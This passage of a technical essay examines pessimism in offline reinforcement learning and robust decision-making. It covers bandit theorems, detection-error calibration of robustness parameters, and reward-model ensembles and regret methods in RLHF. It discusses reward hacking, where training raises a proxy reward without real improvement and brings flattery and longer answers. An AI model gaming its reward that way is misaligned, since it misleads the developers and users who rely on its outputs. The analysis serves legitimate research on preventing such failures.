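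Their method, pessimistic value iteration, extends the rule to problems with many steps. Working backwards from the last step, it estimates what each action would earn, including the value of the state it leads to, and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. It keeps the result between zero and the most that the remaining steps could earn, picks the action with the highest result in each state, and uses that result to estimate values for the step before. If the penalty is at least as large as the estimation error everywhere, the total loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy (the best rule for choosing an action in each state) would take. This bound does not depend on how thinly the record covers everything off that path.

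Jin and colleagues also prove that in linear problems, where rewards and the chances of moving between states are linear functions of known features, no method can have a much better worst case than theirs. Theorists call such a method minimax optimal.

The upper and lower limits differ by a factor that grows with the number of features and steps. With 10 features, 20 steps, 1,000 recorded runs and a 5% chance of failure, the factor is about 800 times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. If that constant were 1, the penalty would be about 25 even for an action taken in every recorded run, which is more than the maximum total reward of 20. The method would then score every action at zero. The theorem supports penalizing uncertainty but doesn't provide a usable penalty.

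### From naive to fully pessimistic

A more general argument for pessimism comes from Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*. They prove an inequality for any true objective and any proxy. After simplification, it is

loss ≤ best true value − highest proxy value + largest overestimate

Suppose the coding agent uses H1 as its proxy and H3 is true. The best true value is Safe's 2, the highest proxy value is Bold's 10, and the largest overestimate is 30, because Bold's true value is −20. The limit is 2 − 10 + 30 = 22, which equals the agent's loss from choosing Bold.

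Buckman and colleagues stress that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A proxy can underestimate most options without much harm, as long as it rates one good option accurately, but one large overestimate can lead to a bad choice. Lowering the proxy wherever it might be too high therefore risks more underestimates in order to avoid the more harmful overestimates.

Their methods have a pessimism setting between 0 and 1, which they call α, though it is unrelated to the weight in alpha-maxmin. At 0, the system uses the recorded averages unadjusted, and at 1, it subtracts the full confidence width from them. In the example with averages of 0.60 and 0.70, the system's choice switches at a setting of about 0.2.

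Buckman and colleagues write that the best pessimism setting generally lies between the extremes, but their guarantee, an upper bound on the loss, can't be used to find it. Raising the setting adds a share of the uncertainty about a good policy to the bound and subtracts the same share of the uncertainty about the least certain policy. That second uncertainty is at least as large, so the bound never gets worse as the setting rises to 1. A designer could find a better setting by trying several, but, as Buckman and colleagues point out, that requires interacting with the environment, which offline reinforcement learning rules out.

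Their experiments used a small grid world and a set of simplified Atari games. The naive method did well when the record came from varied behaviour and badly when it came from a near-optimal player, who leaves most actions untried. A pessimistic method copied the good player and improved on more varied records. The exception was Freeway, where the pessimistic method barely improved on imitation while the naive one came close to optimal for some mixtures of data. Because there was no good way to compute a neural network's uncertainty, the neural-network version of the pessimistic method penalized any departure from the recorded behaviour, and that penalty doesn't shrink as data accumulate.

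They also argue that the worst case is typical, because most real tasks have an enormous number of bad policies and only a few good ones. A policy that looks good on little evidence is therefore probably bad. I find this persuasive, but it is a claim about a prior, so a Bayesian estimate could include it.

### Any width will do

In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) asked whether the theory singles out pessimism. They studied bandits in which the number of trials of each action is fixed, true values lie between 0 and 1, and rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance 1. They considered every rule that subtracts c standard errors from each action's average reward, where c can be positive or negative. A negative c gives an upper confidence bound rule, which favours actions with few trials. Systems that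 can experiment commonly use such rules to explore, but optimism seems perverse when there is no chance to learn from the result.

They prove that every c from the full pessimistic width to the equally large optimistic one, including zero, is minimax optimal up to a logarithmic factor. If every average is within its full width of the truth, then every score is within twice the largest width of the truth, whether the rule is pessimistic or optimistic. Since the rule picks the action with the highest score, its loss is at most four times the largest width, which belongs to the action with the fewest trials. They also show that no method can have a worst-case loss much below the standard error of that action.

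The reason is easier to see with two actions whose values differ by 0.5. The table gives the probability of picking the worse one.

| Rule | 100 trials of the better action, 1 of the worse | 1 trial of the better action, 100 of the worse |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, c = 2.7 | 0.2% | 97% |
| Greedy, c = 0 | 31% | 31% |
| Upper bound, c = −2.7 | 97% | 0.2% |

The pessimistic and optimistic rules each fail badly on logged data that suits the other, so a designer who looks only at the worst case has no reason to prefer either.

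"Up to a logarithmic factor" also allows differences that matter in practice. If we let the gap between the two actions vary from 0 to 1, the worst average loss is about 0.17 for the greedy rule and 0.92 for the pessimistic lower bound rule. The theorem is also loose for small records. With two actions, its guarantee exceeds 1, the largest possible loss, until the less-tried action has about 210 trials.

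### How often pessimism wins

Xiao and colleagues then compared the rules on individual problems. The lower bound rule does well if the record covers at least one good action thoroughly. The upper bound rule does well if the record covers every action worse than some good action. The greedy rule needs both kinds of coverage.

The condition that favors pessimism is easier to meet. Suppose someone picks half of the actions at random and gives them unlimited data, and gives the rest one trial each. Xiao and colleagues show that the lower bound rule then has a smaller limit on its loss than the upper bound rule with probability at least 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of ways to pick the half. That minimum is only 50% with two actions, but it is 99.6% with ten, where N is 252.

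Since a smaller limit need not mean a smaller loss, they also ran simulations. They spaced the true values roughly evenly, sampled up to 10,000 combinations of values and coverage for each number of actions, and counted how often each rule had the lowest average loss. With two actions, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each won on half of the problems. As the number of actions grew, the pessimistic rule's share of wins quickly approached 1.

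They constructed the exceptions with 100 actions whose values were 0.01 apart. When the best or the tenth-best action made up 30% of the record and the others shared the rest equally, the lower bound rule did best. When the record contained almost no data on the best action, or on the best ten, and covered the others evenly, the upper bound rule did best. They ran each rule 500 times on each record.

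This is the paper's most practical argument for pessimism, and it depends on an assumption about where data come from. If people tend to record what works, coverage is better than random and the case for pessimism is stronger. But if a company has thoroughly documented a mediocre routine and never tried alternatives, pessimism will keep it in that routine.

### No rule is best on every problem

A method could still be attractive if its loss were close to the smallest possible on each problem. In ordinary bandits, where the system can experiment, some methods achieve a version of this over the long run. Xiao and colleagues prove that no method can do so when the system has only a fixed record.

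Suppose the record has 100 trials of each of two actions whose true values differ by 0.3. Picking the action with the higher average gives the wrong answer 1.7% of the time. Another rule adds 0.2 to the first action's average before comparing them. If the first action is better, this rule is wrong only 0.02% of the time, about 80 times less often. If the second is better, it is wrong 24% of the time. The added 0.2 is small enough that the rule's worst case is still respectable, so the rule is among the methods used to set the standard for each problem.

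No method can match both this rule and its mirror image without knowing which action is better. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that picking the higher average balances the two cases as well as any method can, yet picking the higher average still does 80 times worse than the standard in each. The ratio grows with more data. With 400 trials of each action and a head start of 0.1, it exceeds 1,400, although all the error rates are tiny by then.

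### The criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues then propose a criterion that does separate the rules. They divide the loss on each problem by the difficulty of predicting the best action's value, which they define as the smallest average error a good estimator could achieve if told which action was best. A loss therefore counts for more when the record contains better information about the best action.

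In the two-action table, for example, a rough measure of difficulty is the average error of the best action's sample average, which is 0.08 with 100 trials and 0.80 with one.

| Rule | Worst loss | Worst loss relative to difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, c = 2.7 | 0.49 | 0.6 |
| Greedy, c = 0 | 0.15 | 1.9 |
| Upper bound, c = −2.7 | 0.49 | 6.1 |

The greedy rule is best by the first measure and the lower bound rule by the second. Xiao and colleagues prove the second result in general. The lower bound rule's worst relative loss grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of trials, while the relative loss of the other two rules can exceed that rate by an arbitrarily large factor on some records.

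This justifies pessimism only to someone who accepts the weighting. A hospital might accept it, since it could defend missing a treatment that its records barely mention, but not one that they clearly support. A drug company looking for a breakthrough probably wouldn't. Xiao and colleagues themselves describe the result as a characterization of pessimism.

### Why the theorems don't conflict

Jin and colleagues conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal, while Xiao and colleagues find that almost any method is. Both are right, because they apply "minimax" to different quantities. Jin and colleagues let the data vary from problem to problem, and their limit on all methods concerns the loss divided by the uncertainty that the data leave about the value of the best policy. This is the same kind of weighting as Xiao and colleagues' criterion. Xiao and colleagues' first result fixes the number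 of trials of each action and does not divide the loss. The two sets of theorems cover some of the same cases, since a bandit is a linear problem with one step.

In *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, Yin and Wang (2021) prove that a pessimistic method is nearly optimal on individual problems, which seems to contradict Xiao and colleagues more directly. But they assume that the record includes every action that some optimal policy would take. They also use a different, local standard, which is how well any method could do on a problem and its hardest alternative taken together. A rule that happens to favor the right action on one problem gains nothing by that standard, because it does badly on the alternative.

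Their method also improves the penalty by estimating the variance of outcomes from the record instead of assuming it is as large as possible. In the first example, if rewards from the action with 25 trials had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, its standard error would be 0.02. With the same c, its lower bound would be about 0.65, above the other action's 0.57, so the method would favour the action with fewer trials.

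### What a confidence level settles

A designer can set c by choosing a confidence level, such as the conventional 95%, because the formula converts one into the other. But a confidence level states how often the bounds should hold, and the designer still has to decide how much expected reward to give up for that assurance. The theorems give no basis for that decision, because Xiao and colleagues' guarantee is the same for every c in the range.

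The formula is also cautious by construction. Even if the designer accepts a 100% chance of failure, c is 1.18 for two actions, more than twice the 0.53 at which the choice in the example switches. The formula therefore never selects the action with the average of 0.70, whatever confidence level the designer enters.

The lower bound rule's choice also depends on how many actions the system considers. Suppose one action averages 0.60 over 10,000 trials and another averages 0.95 over 64 trials. The rule selects the second if c is below about 3.04. With two actions and a 5% chance that the bounds fail, c is 2.7, so the system takes the second. If the designer adds 98 obviously useless actions, c rises to 3.9 and the system takes the first, although the evidence about the original two hasn't changed. Maximin has a similar weakness, since adding an unlikely hypothesis to the list can change its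 choice.

### Newer theory

Recent surveys still teach pessimism as the default. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) calls it the generic recipe for offline decisions and gives the example of concentrating on treatments backed by scientific evidence. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is more explicit about the drawback that the resulting policy avoids regions where the data are uninformative, even if their true value might be high. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example where the lower bound rule succeeds partly because it "trusts" the preference of the dataset, in which the best action happens to have many trials, as in the first column of the two-action table.

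Other researchers now doubt that pessimism is a good default. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* cites evidence that systems generalize better when they cover more states and actions, and suggests that pessimism may harm generalization by keeping them close to the recorded data. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* objects that planning for the worst model in a set amounts to putting all the probability on that model.

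*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) follows what it calls a neutral Bayesian principle, between optimism and pessimism. In its review of earlier systems, MBPO, which has no penalty, did worse on offline benchmarks than MOPO, a similar method with one. But MuZero Unplugged performed strongly without a penalty on a collection that included 200 million recorded Atari transitions. These results fit the theory reasonably well, because the rules differ most where data are sparse, and a record of 200 million transitions has fewer sparse areas.

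### When the objective is uncertain

Buckman and colleagues' inequality applies unchanged to uncertain objectives, because it holds for any proxy, whether or not the proxy was estimated from data. It gives a designer a reason to worry more about overestimates than underestimates. But a designer can't use it to decide how far to lower the proxy, because that depends on the largest overestimate, which nobody knows.

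The confidence widths do not carry over to uncertain objectives. Jin and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards come from the problem the system will face. If those rewards are proxy scores, more trials only make the estimate of the proxy's average more precise. Suppose the action with 10,000 trials is worth 0.40 and the proxy overrates it by 0.20. Its lower bound of 0.57 is then too high, and a million more trials would bring the bound closer to 0.60. The coding agent's credence in H3 doesn't come from trials at all, so it has no standard error to multiply by c.

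The symmetry behind Xiao and colleagues' first result may also fail here. When all values lie between 0 and 1, missing a good action can lose as much value as taking a bad one, so optimism and pessimism do equally well in the worst case. The coding agent's possible losses are unequal. Compared with the best action, it loses 8 if it chooses Safe and H1 is true, but 22 if it chooses Bold and H3 is true. This is a reason for caution that the bandit theorems don't cover, and it depends on the values in the table, which the designer has to defend separately.

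The record might still be evidence about the objective. If the company's engineers have made thousands of small changes and hardly any full rewrites, they may know something about what customers tolerate, and a rule that stays close to the record benefits from that knowledge even if nobody has written it down. But they may have avoided rewrites only because rewrites took them months, and that reason wouldn't apply to an agent that can finish one in an afternoon.

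## Can the parameter be set by what the data cannot rule out?

*A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) proposes a statistical way for economists to choose θ in the multiplier rule. Each θ implies a worst-case model, which is the distribution that the imagined adversary picks. The agent has reason to worry about that model if it could not rule the model out with its data, but if it could easily do so, θ is too small.

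Economists often assume that people know the true model of the economy, reasoning that with endless data people would have noticed any mistake. Anderson and colleagues instead assume that people have finite data, discard the models they can reject with it, and stay cautious about the rest.

### How hard two models are to tell apart

Hansen, Sargent and Wang (2002), in *Robust Permanent Income and Pricing with Filtering*, use a detection error probability to measure how hard it is to tell the agent's own model from the worst-case model. Suppose a statistician receives a record generated by one of the two models and picks whichever model makes the record more probable. The detection error probability is the average of her chance of error when the agent's model is true and her chance of error when the worst-case model is true. It is 50% if she can only guess and close to zero if she can almost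 always identify the right model. The designer picks a reasonable probability, such as 10%, and finds the θ that produces it.

The calculation is short when the models differ only in the mean of a normal variable. Suppose the agent's model says that each of T independent observations has mean 0 and variance 1, and the worst case moves the mean to −w. The logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods (worst case over agent's model) is then

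−w × (sum of the observations) − Tw²/2

If the agent's model is true, this quantity is normal with mean −Tw²/2 and variance Tw². The statistician errs when it is above zero, which is w√T/2 standard deviations above its mean. The other mistake has the same probability by symmetry, so

detection error probability = Φ(−w√T/2)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a number. Since Φ(−1.28) is 10%, a 10% target allows w = 2.56/√T, which is 0.26 for 100 observations and 0.18 for 200.

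For more complicated models, Anderson and colleagues derive an upper limit on the error. In the normal case the limit is half of exp(−Tw²/8), which can be well above the true error. With T = 200 observations, a designer who set the limit to 10% would allow a shift of w = 0.25, where the true error is 3.6%.

To get from w to θ, suppose an action is worth m on average and its value has a standard deviation of s. Under the multiplier rule, the adversary moves the mean down by s/θ standard deviations, and the score is m − s²/(2θ). Setting s/θ equal to 2.56/√T gives

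score = m − 1.28 × s/√T

The last factor is the standard error, so if the designer sets θ separately for each action, the multiplier rule is a lower confidence bound with c = 1.28. A 5% target gives c = 1.64.

### Doubt in asset prices

Shares have returned much more than safe bonds, and ordinary risk aversion explains little of the difference because total consumption fluctuates so little. Anderson and colleagues put the extra return at about 0.25 per unit of standard deviation each quarter. In their models, doubt about the model contributes an amount equal to the shift w. With 200 quarters of data, a contribution of 0.18 corresponds to a detection error of 10%, and 0.40 to an error of 0.2%. They conclude that plausible doubts account for a substantial fraction of the extra return, but not all of it.

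Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009) used the same measure on Tallarini's model, whose consumer needed a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 to match asset prices. QuantEcon reworks the calculation with 235 quarters of data and consumption growth that follows a random walk.

| Detection error probability | Risk aversion that has the same effect |
|---|---|
| 20% | 23 |
| 10% | 34 |
| 5% | 44 |
| 1% | 62 |

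At 10%, the worst case lowers consumption growth from about 0.50% a quarter to 0.41%. Few people would notice such a change, but after sixty years it leaves consumption about 18% lower. The consumer would give up about 0.25% of her consumption to remove the fluctuations alone, and between 8% and 9% to remove her doubts as well.

Barillas, Hansen and Sargent report in their abstract that plausible detection errors bring the price of model uncertainty close to what the data require. The error has to fall to about 3% for the model to match the required figure fully, and at 10% the model reaches about two thirds of it. This doesn't show that investors have such doubts, since the evidence is the prices that the doubts are meant to explain.

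### Choosing a radius

Operations researchers face a similar choice in distributionally robust optimization, which applies maximin to every distribution within some distance, or radius, of an estimated one. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* measures how fast an action's worst expected cost rises as the radius grows from zero. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that, for small radii, the worst-case problem amounts to trading expected cost against this sensitivity. If relative entropy measures the distance, the worst expected value is roughly

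mean − standard deviation × √(2 × radius)

Bold's standard deviation is 8.8 and Middle's is 1.8, so Bold loses value about five times as fast.

The most direct way to choose the radius is to make the set large enough to contain the true distribution with, say, 95% probability, which is called a coverage guarantee. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* (Balter and Pelsser, 2015) describes how Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) derive such radii from the statistical distribution of the distance measure. With three categories and N records, the radius is about 5.99/(2N), or 0.03 for 100 records.

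A designer may only need an action's worst expected value in the set to lie below its true expected value with 95% probability, which is weaker than requiring the set to contain the whole true distribution. For one action at a time, a radius of about 2.71/(2N) achieves this, and the score is then the mean minus 1.64 standard errors.

Cross-validation sets the radius without a confidence level. The designer holds out part of the data, uses the rest to choose actions at several radii, and keeps the radius whose actions do best on the held-out part. Because the held-out part comes from the same source, this corrects for small samples but not for differences between the data and the cases the agent will meet.

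Balter and Pelsser think it is a mistake to rely on past data, because those data have already shaped the baseline model and cannot guarantee anything about the future. They imagine a test on future data, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the baseline and a 20% chance of missing a false one, and keep every model that the test would fail to detect. For a constant shift, this allows w = 2.49/√T, almost the same value as a 10% detection error gives. Their T, however, is how long the agent expects its model to stay valid. If a company's wishes are likely to change within months, T is short and the set of models is wide, however long the company's records are.

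### The numbers for the coding agent

Suppose the designer has records from N similar projects, in which the three hypotheses turned out to be true 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The agent prefers Middle when N is small and Bold once N is large enough.

| Standard | Projects needed before the agent takes Bold |
|---|---|
| Detection error of 20% | 110 |
| Detection error of 10% | 260 |
| Detection error of 5% | 420 |
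| 95% confidence in a lower bound on each action's value | 290 |
| 95% confidence that the set contains the true shares | 650 |

With 200 projects, a designer who aims for a 20% detection error lets the agent rewrite the whole program, and one who aims for 10% doesn't. Nothing in the theory favours either figure. Hansen and Sargent (2010), in *Wanting Robustness in Macroeconomics*, say that detection errors can discipline how much robustness is plausible, which is a weaker claim than that they determine it. Anderson and colleagues call the method only one way to discipline robustness and suggest also looking at how much value is lost through caution. The detection error doesn't measure that loss. It weights the statistician's two mistakes equally, although wrongly trusting the agent's credences could lose the company's customers and wrongly doubting them would only delay some features.

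A 10% target doesn't even determine θ, because each action has its own worst case. The detection rows in the table use the worst case against Bold. At the same θ, the adversary distorts the credences less against Middle, so the distortion is harder to detect. With 1,000 projects, a 10% target gives a θ of about 114 if the designer tests the worst case against Bold, and about 23 if they test the one against Middle. The agent picks Bold at 114 and Middle at 23. Both settings are consistent, because each leads the agent to pick the action whose worst case the designer tested.

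Balter and Pelsser object that choosing θ by detection errors makes it depend on the decision problem. Users of this method solve the problem for some θ, check whether the resulting worst case is plausible, and try another θ if it isn't. Balter and Pelsser instead fix the set of models before considering any decision, so they evaluate every action against the same set.

### Taking the number to a new problem

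Whether θ can be reused in a new setting depends on whether it represents doubt or dislike of risk. Anderson and colleagues point out that θ needs to be reset if it represents doubt, because the same value can imply a worst case that is hard to detect in one setting and easy to detect in another.

QuantEcon compares two models of consumption growth, one in which every shock to consumption is permanent and one in which consumption drifts back to a trend. The same θ shifts the mean only about a fifth as far in the second model, so θ must be about a fifth as large there to keep the detection error the same. Barillas, Hansen and Sargent report that the two models imply virtually identical asset prices once the detection errors match.

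Hansen and colleagues got a similar result when they hid part of the economy's state from the consumer. At one setting of θ, the detection error fell from 26% to 15%, because the adversary could also distort the consumer's estimate of what she couldn't see. When they matched the detection errors, the hidden information made little difference to the price of uncertainty. They distrust this result because the statistician compares only two models, and would find detection harder if she had to consider the richer family of alternatives that hidden information creates.

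The way an agent divides its work can also change what θ does. Suppose the coding agent carries out its plan in 100 steps, each worth a hundredth of the values in the table. It decides each step separately with θ at 20 and learns nothing in between. At each step, the adversary faces the same penalty as before for raising the probability of H3 but gains only a hundredth as much from doing so. Bold's scores add up to 5.78 over the 100 steps, compared with 3.06 for a single decision, and the agent chooses Bold every time. To restore the original caution, the designer would have to lower θ to 0.2.

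Hansen and Miao find the same effect when they divide time into ever shorter intervals. If the penalty for changing the credences stays fixed, the agent's caution about them disappears in the limit, while ordinary risk aversion and caution about the probabilities within each model survive. They propose shrinking the penalty in proportion to the interval, but admit that there is no perfect way to transfer these parameters between settings. Agents that write software work in small steps, so a designer who calibrated θ on whole projects could get an agent with almost no caution about its credences.

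### When the data say nothing about values

The table assumed records of which hypothesis proved true, but a company's logs mostly record outcomes, such as how fast the program ran and how many customers left. H1, H2 and H3 assign different values to those outcomes but the same probabilities, so every log is equally probable under all three. The likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and the detection error is 50% for any log length and any θ.

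A 10% target then places no lower limit on θ, so the agent may be as pessimistic as the rule allows. At that limit it applies maximin over all three hypotheses and chooses Safe. A designer could make the opposite mistake by counting 10,000 logged outcomes as T, which would make θ very large and lead the agent to choose Bold.

People's judgments can provide the missing evidence. Suppose the agent shows engineers examples of rewrites, and each engineer approves with 70% probability if H1 or H2 is true and 40% if H3 is true. About 17 independent judgments would then reduce the chance of confusing H3 with the others to 10%. These probabilities are assumptions about how approval reflects what the company wants, and 17 judgments would be too few if the engineers shared a misunderstanding.

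Such judgments also provide a different kind of evidence from the project records. They help to show what this company wants, but they hardly test whether H3 is true for 10% of companies. With θ at 20, the adversary raises that share to 32% against Bold. Even if the designer learned for certain what one company wanted, the chance of confusing the two sets of credences would still be 39%. Reducing that chance to 10% would take about 20 companies whose wishes are known, and someone would have to decide which companies are similar enough to count.

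## What happens when pessimism is applied to learned reward models?

The engineers who approve or reject sample rewrites produce a small amount of the kind of data that developers use to train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Most reward models assume that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores mean even odds, and a difference of 1 means a 73% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring response.

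Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the language model as it was before this stage of training. The training objective is

average reward − drift penalty × relative entropy of the trained model with respect to the reference model

and the best solution has a simple form, where ∝ means "proportional to":

probability of a response ∝ its probability under the reference model × exp(reward / drift penalty)

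Suppose the reference model gives a certain response once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10 and every other response 0. The trained model gives that response about 1.5% of the time with a drift penalty of 2, and 69% of the time with a drift penalty of 1.

Training that raises the score without improving the responses is called reward hacking. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) cites the standard demonstration, in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) trained language models against a proxy reward model and checked the results with a stronger "gold" one. The proxy score kept rising with training, while the gold score rose and then fell. Models that hack their rewards also tend to flatter the user and write longer answers.

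### Ensembles of reward models

An early remedy was to train several reward models (an ensemble) and lower the reward where their scores differ. In 2023, Thomas Coste and colleagues compared three rules for combining the scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting λ times the variance from the mean. According to Hahami and colleagues' summary, the ensembles had three to ten members, and the pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking.

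Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reached similar conclusions the same year, for training and for best-of-N selection, in which the language model writes N responses and the reward model picks one. They also found that ensemble members can share mistakes, and that the lowest score can be a worse guide than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. If all ten members overrate long answers by the same amount, their scores don't differ, and all three rules give the same inflated reward.

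The pessimistic rules also depend on the zero points of the reward models, as maximin depends on those of the value hypotheses. Suppose one model scores response A at 3 and response B at 2, while a second model scores A at 1 and B at 2. The lowest scores are 1 for A and 2 for B, so the minimum rule picks B. Subtracting 4 from both of the first model's scores doesn't change its predictions about people's preferences, which depend only on the difference between the scores. But the lowest scores are now −1 for A and −2 for B, so the rule picks A. The variance rule also switches from B to A, while the mean scores of A and B are tied in both cases. Data on people's comparisons can't show which version is right, so developers have to choose a common zero.

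### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from the multiplier rule in a preprint without experiments. They apply it to a probability distribution over scores instead of credences over value hypotheses, so the reward for a response is −θ ln E[exp(−score/θ)]. This reward is close to the mean score when θ is very large and close to the lowest score when θ is near zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it is exactly the mean minus the variance over 2θ, so λ is 1/(2θ).

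Suppose eight models in an ensemble of ten score a response at 2 and the other two score it at −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| θ | Exact rule | Mean − variance/(2θ) | Adversary's weight on the two low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| infinite | 1.40 | 1.40 | 20% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 31% |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 99% |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 | nearly 100% |
| approaching 0 | −1 | minus infinity | 100% |

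The variance rule's reward is too high at a moderate θ and too low at a small one, as it was for Bold. When θ is below 0.3, the reward is less than −1, the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a reward.

They still recommend the variance rule as the default, arguing that small ensembles provide little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its variance. But small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five models, the typical error is about 71%. And if a fifth of all the reward models one could train would score the response at −1, an ensemble of three has a 51% chance of containing none of them. All the rules would then score the response at 2, however small θ is.

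The variance also has to reflect real uncertainty about what people want. A person gives the same label whether they are 51% or 99% sure that one response is better, so the usual training data lack information needed for the correction. Hahami and colleagues suggest asking evaluators how confident they are, which is easy when the evaluator is an AI model.

### Should the drift penalty also set θ?

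Hahami and colleagues set θ equal to the drift penalty, which developers have to choose anyway. This makes λ equal to one over twice the drift penalty and leaves nothing further to tune. They call this a principled default, but say that they set the two equal for simplicity and that θ and the drift penalty play distinct roles and need not be equal.

Tying θ to the drift penalty does have two advantages. θ and the penalty are both in units of reward, so a developer who rescales the reward model and adjusts the penalty to match also adjusts θ. The tie also makes the system more pessimistic when a low drift penalty lets training push harder towards high scores, which is when errors in the reward model do the most damage.

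Under the solution above, each reward model used alone would multiply a response's reference probability by exp(score / drift penalty). With a drift penalty of 1, that factor is 7.39 for a score of 2 and 0.37 for a score of −1. Using the mean score is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the ten models' factors, while the tied pessimistic rule takes their harmonic mean. For the disputed response, which eight models score at 2 and two at −1, these means are 4.06 and 1.53. A response that all ten models score at 1 has a factor of 2.72, so it beats the disputed response under the pessimistic rule but loses to it under the mean.

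But the same objective can also support optimism. Researchers sometimes treat the trained model as the result of Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and exp(reward / drift penalty) as the likelihood. Hahami and colleagues show that averaging over the uncertain reward then reverses the signs in the formula, so that it rewards uncertainty. In the example, the formula now uses the ordinary average of the factors, 5.98, which raises the disputed response's score from 1.4 to 1.79. The drift penalty therefore doesn't imply pessimism by itself; the pessimism comes from the adversary, whose penalty is chosen separately.

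Tying θ to the drift penalty is better described as a convenient convention than as a principle, because tying it to any fixed multiple of the penalty would have the same practical advantages. Hahami and colleagues allow for such a multiple and say that it reflects the desired degree of pessimism, which brings the free parameter back. The drift penalty also does not depend on how good the ensemble is. A developer with well-calibrated models and one with ten near-copies would get the same λ if they used the same penalty. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely tuned λ has been making up for poor calibration, and if so, fixing the value of λ would remove a useful correction.

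### Worst-case value or worst-case regret

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026, preprint) applies pessimism to regret instead of reward. Regret is the shortfall from the best response available under the true scores, as in the minimax regret rule that picked Middle for the coding agent.

Suppose the proxy scores three responses at 3, 2 and 0, and an adversary can change the true scores by a total of 2. Giving each of the first two responses half the time yields the highest guaranteed reward. The worst the adversary can do is take 2 points from one of them, which leaves an average reward of 1.5. Minimizing worst-case regret, the shortfall from the best response, instead means giving the first response 75% of the time and the second 25%. This policy's regret is at most 0.75, whereas the even split's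 regret reaches 1.5 if the adversary raises the first response's score to 5.

As the budget grows from zero, the regret policy moves from always giving the top response to spreading its probability evenly over all responses. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case policy. But reward hacking largely involves wrong rankings. If the true reward were 0 for the first response and 2 for the second, the even split would earn 1 and the regret policy would earn 0.5.

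During training, the method adds a bonus to responses that have a high proxy score but a low probability under the current model, so the model keeps producing alternatives to its most likely response. Wang and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with half a billion parameters, using five random seeds. Their proxy agreed with a larger gold reward model on 85.7% of pairs. They recorded drift from the starting model but did not penalize it. The table gives each method's highest gain in gold score over the starting model, and the gain in proxy score at the same point.

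| Method | Highest gold gain | Proxy gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Regret rule, budget growing with drift | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO, no correction | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, no correction | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, mean minus a variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Under GRPO, a training method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, both ensemble rules and the worst-case rule did worse than training with no correction. Earlier reports had found that ensembles help. But the comparison uses each method's peak performance, and a developer without a gold model wouldn't know when to stop training to get it. The comparison also ignores how much each method's performance falls after its peak.

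The regret rule also benefited from tuning. Wang and colleagues set its starting budget by comparing proxy and gold scores on a pilot set, and tuned its other settings on a validation set scored by the stronger model. The worst-case rule received the same budget information, but a budget that suits one rule may not suit the other. The results are a reason to test regret on larger models, but they don't show that worst-case training fails at every budget.

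### Choosing among many responses

Developers can also apply pessimism after training, when they use a reward model to select one of many responses and are therefore subject to the optimizer's curse. In another preprint, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measure how unusual a response is without using an ensemble. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The second network's error should be small on similar responses and large on unusual ones, so they subtract λ times the error from the reward.

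They drew up to 512 responses per question from the 3-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, MATH-500 contains harder ones, and BigBench-Hard contains varied reasoning tasks. They trained the second network only on responses to GSM8K's training questions. The table shows the share of correct answers with 512 candidates per question.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
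|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

The penalty limits the damage, but its advantage is smaller when a developer using the reward model alone draws the best number of candidates instead of 512. On GSM8K, the reward model alone then reaches 79.3%, compared with 82.6% when combined with the penalty.

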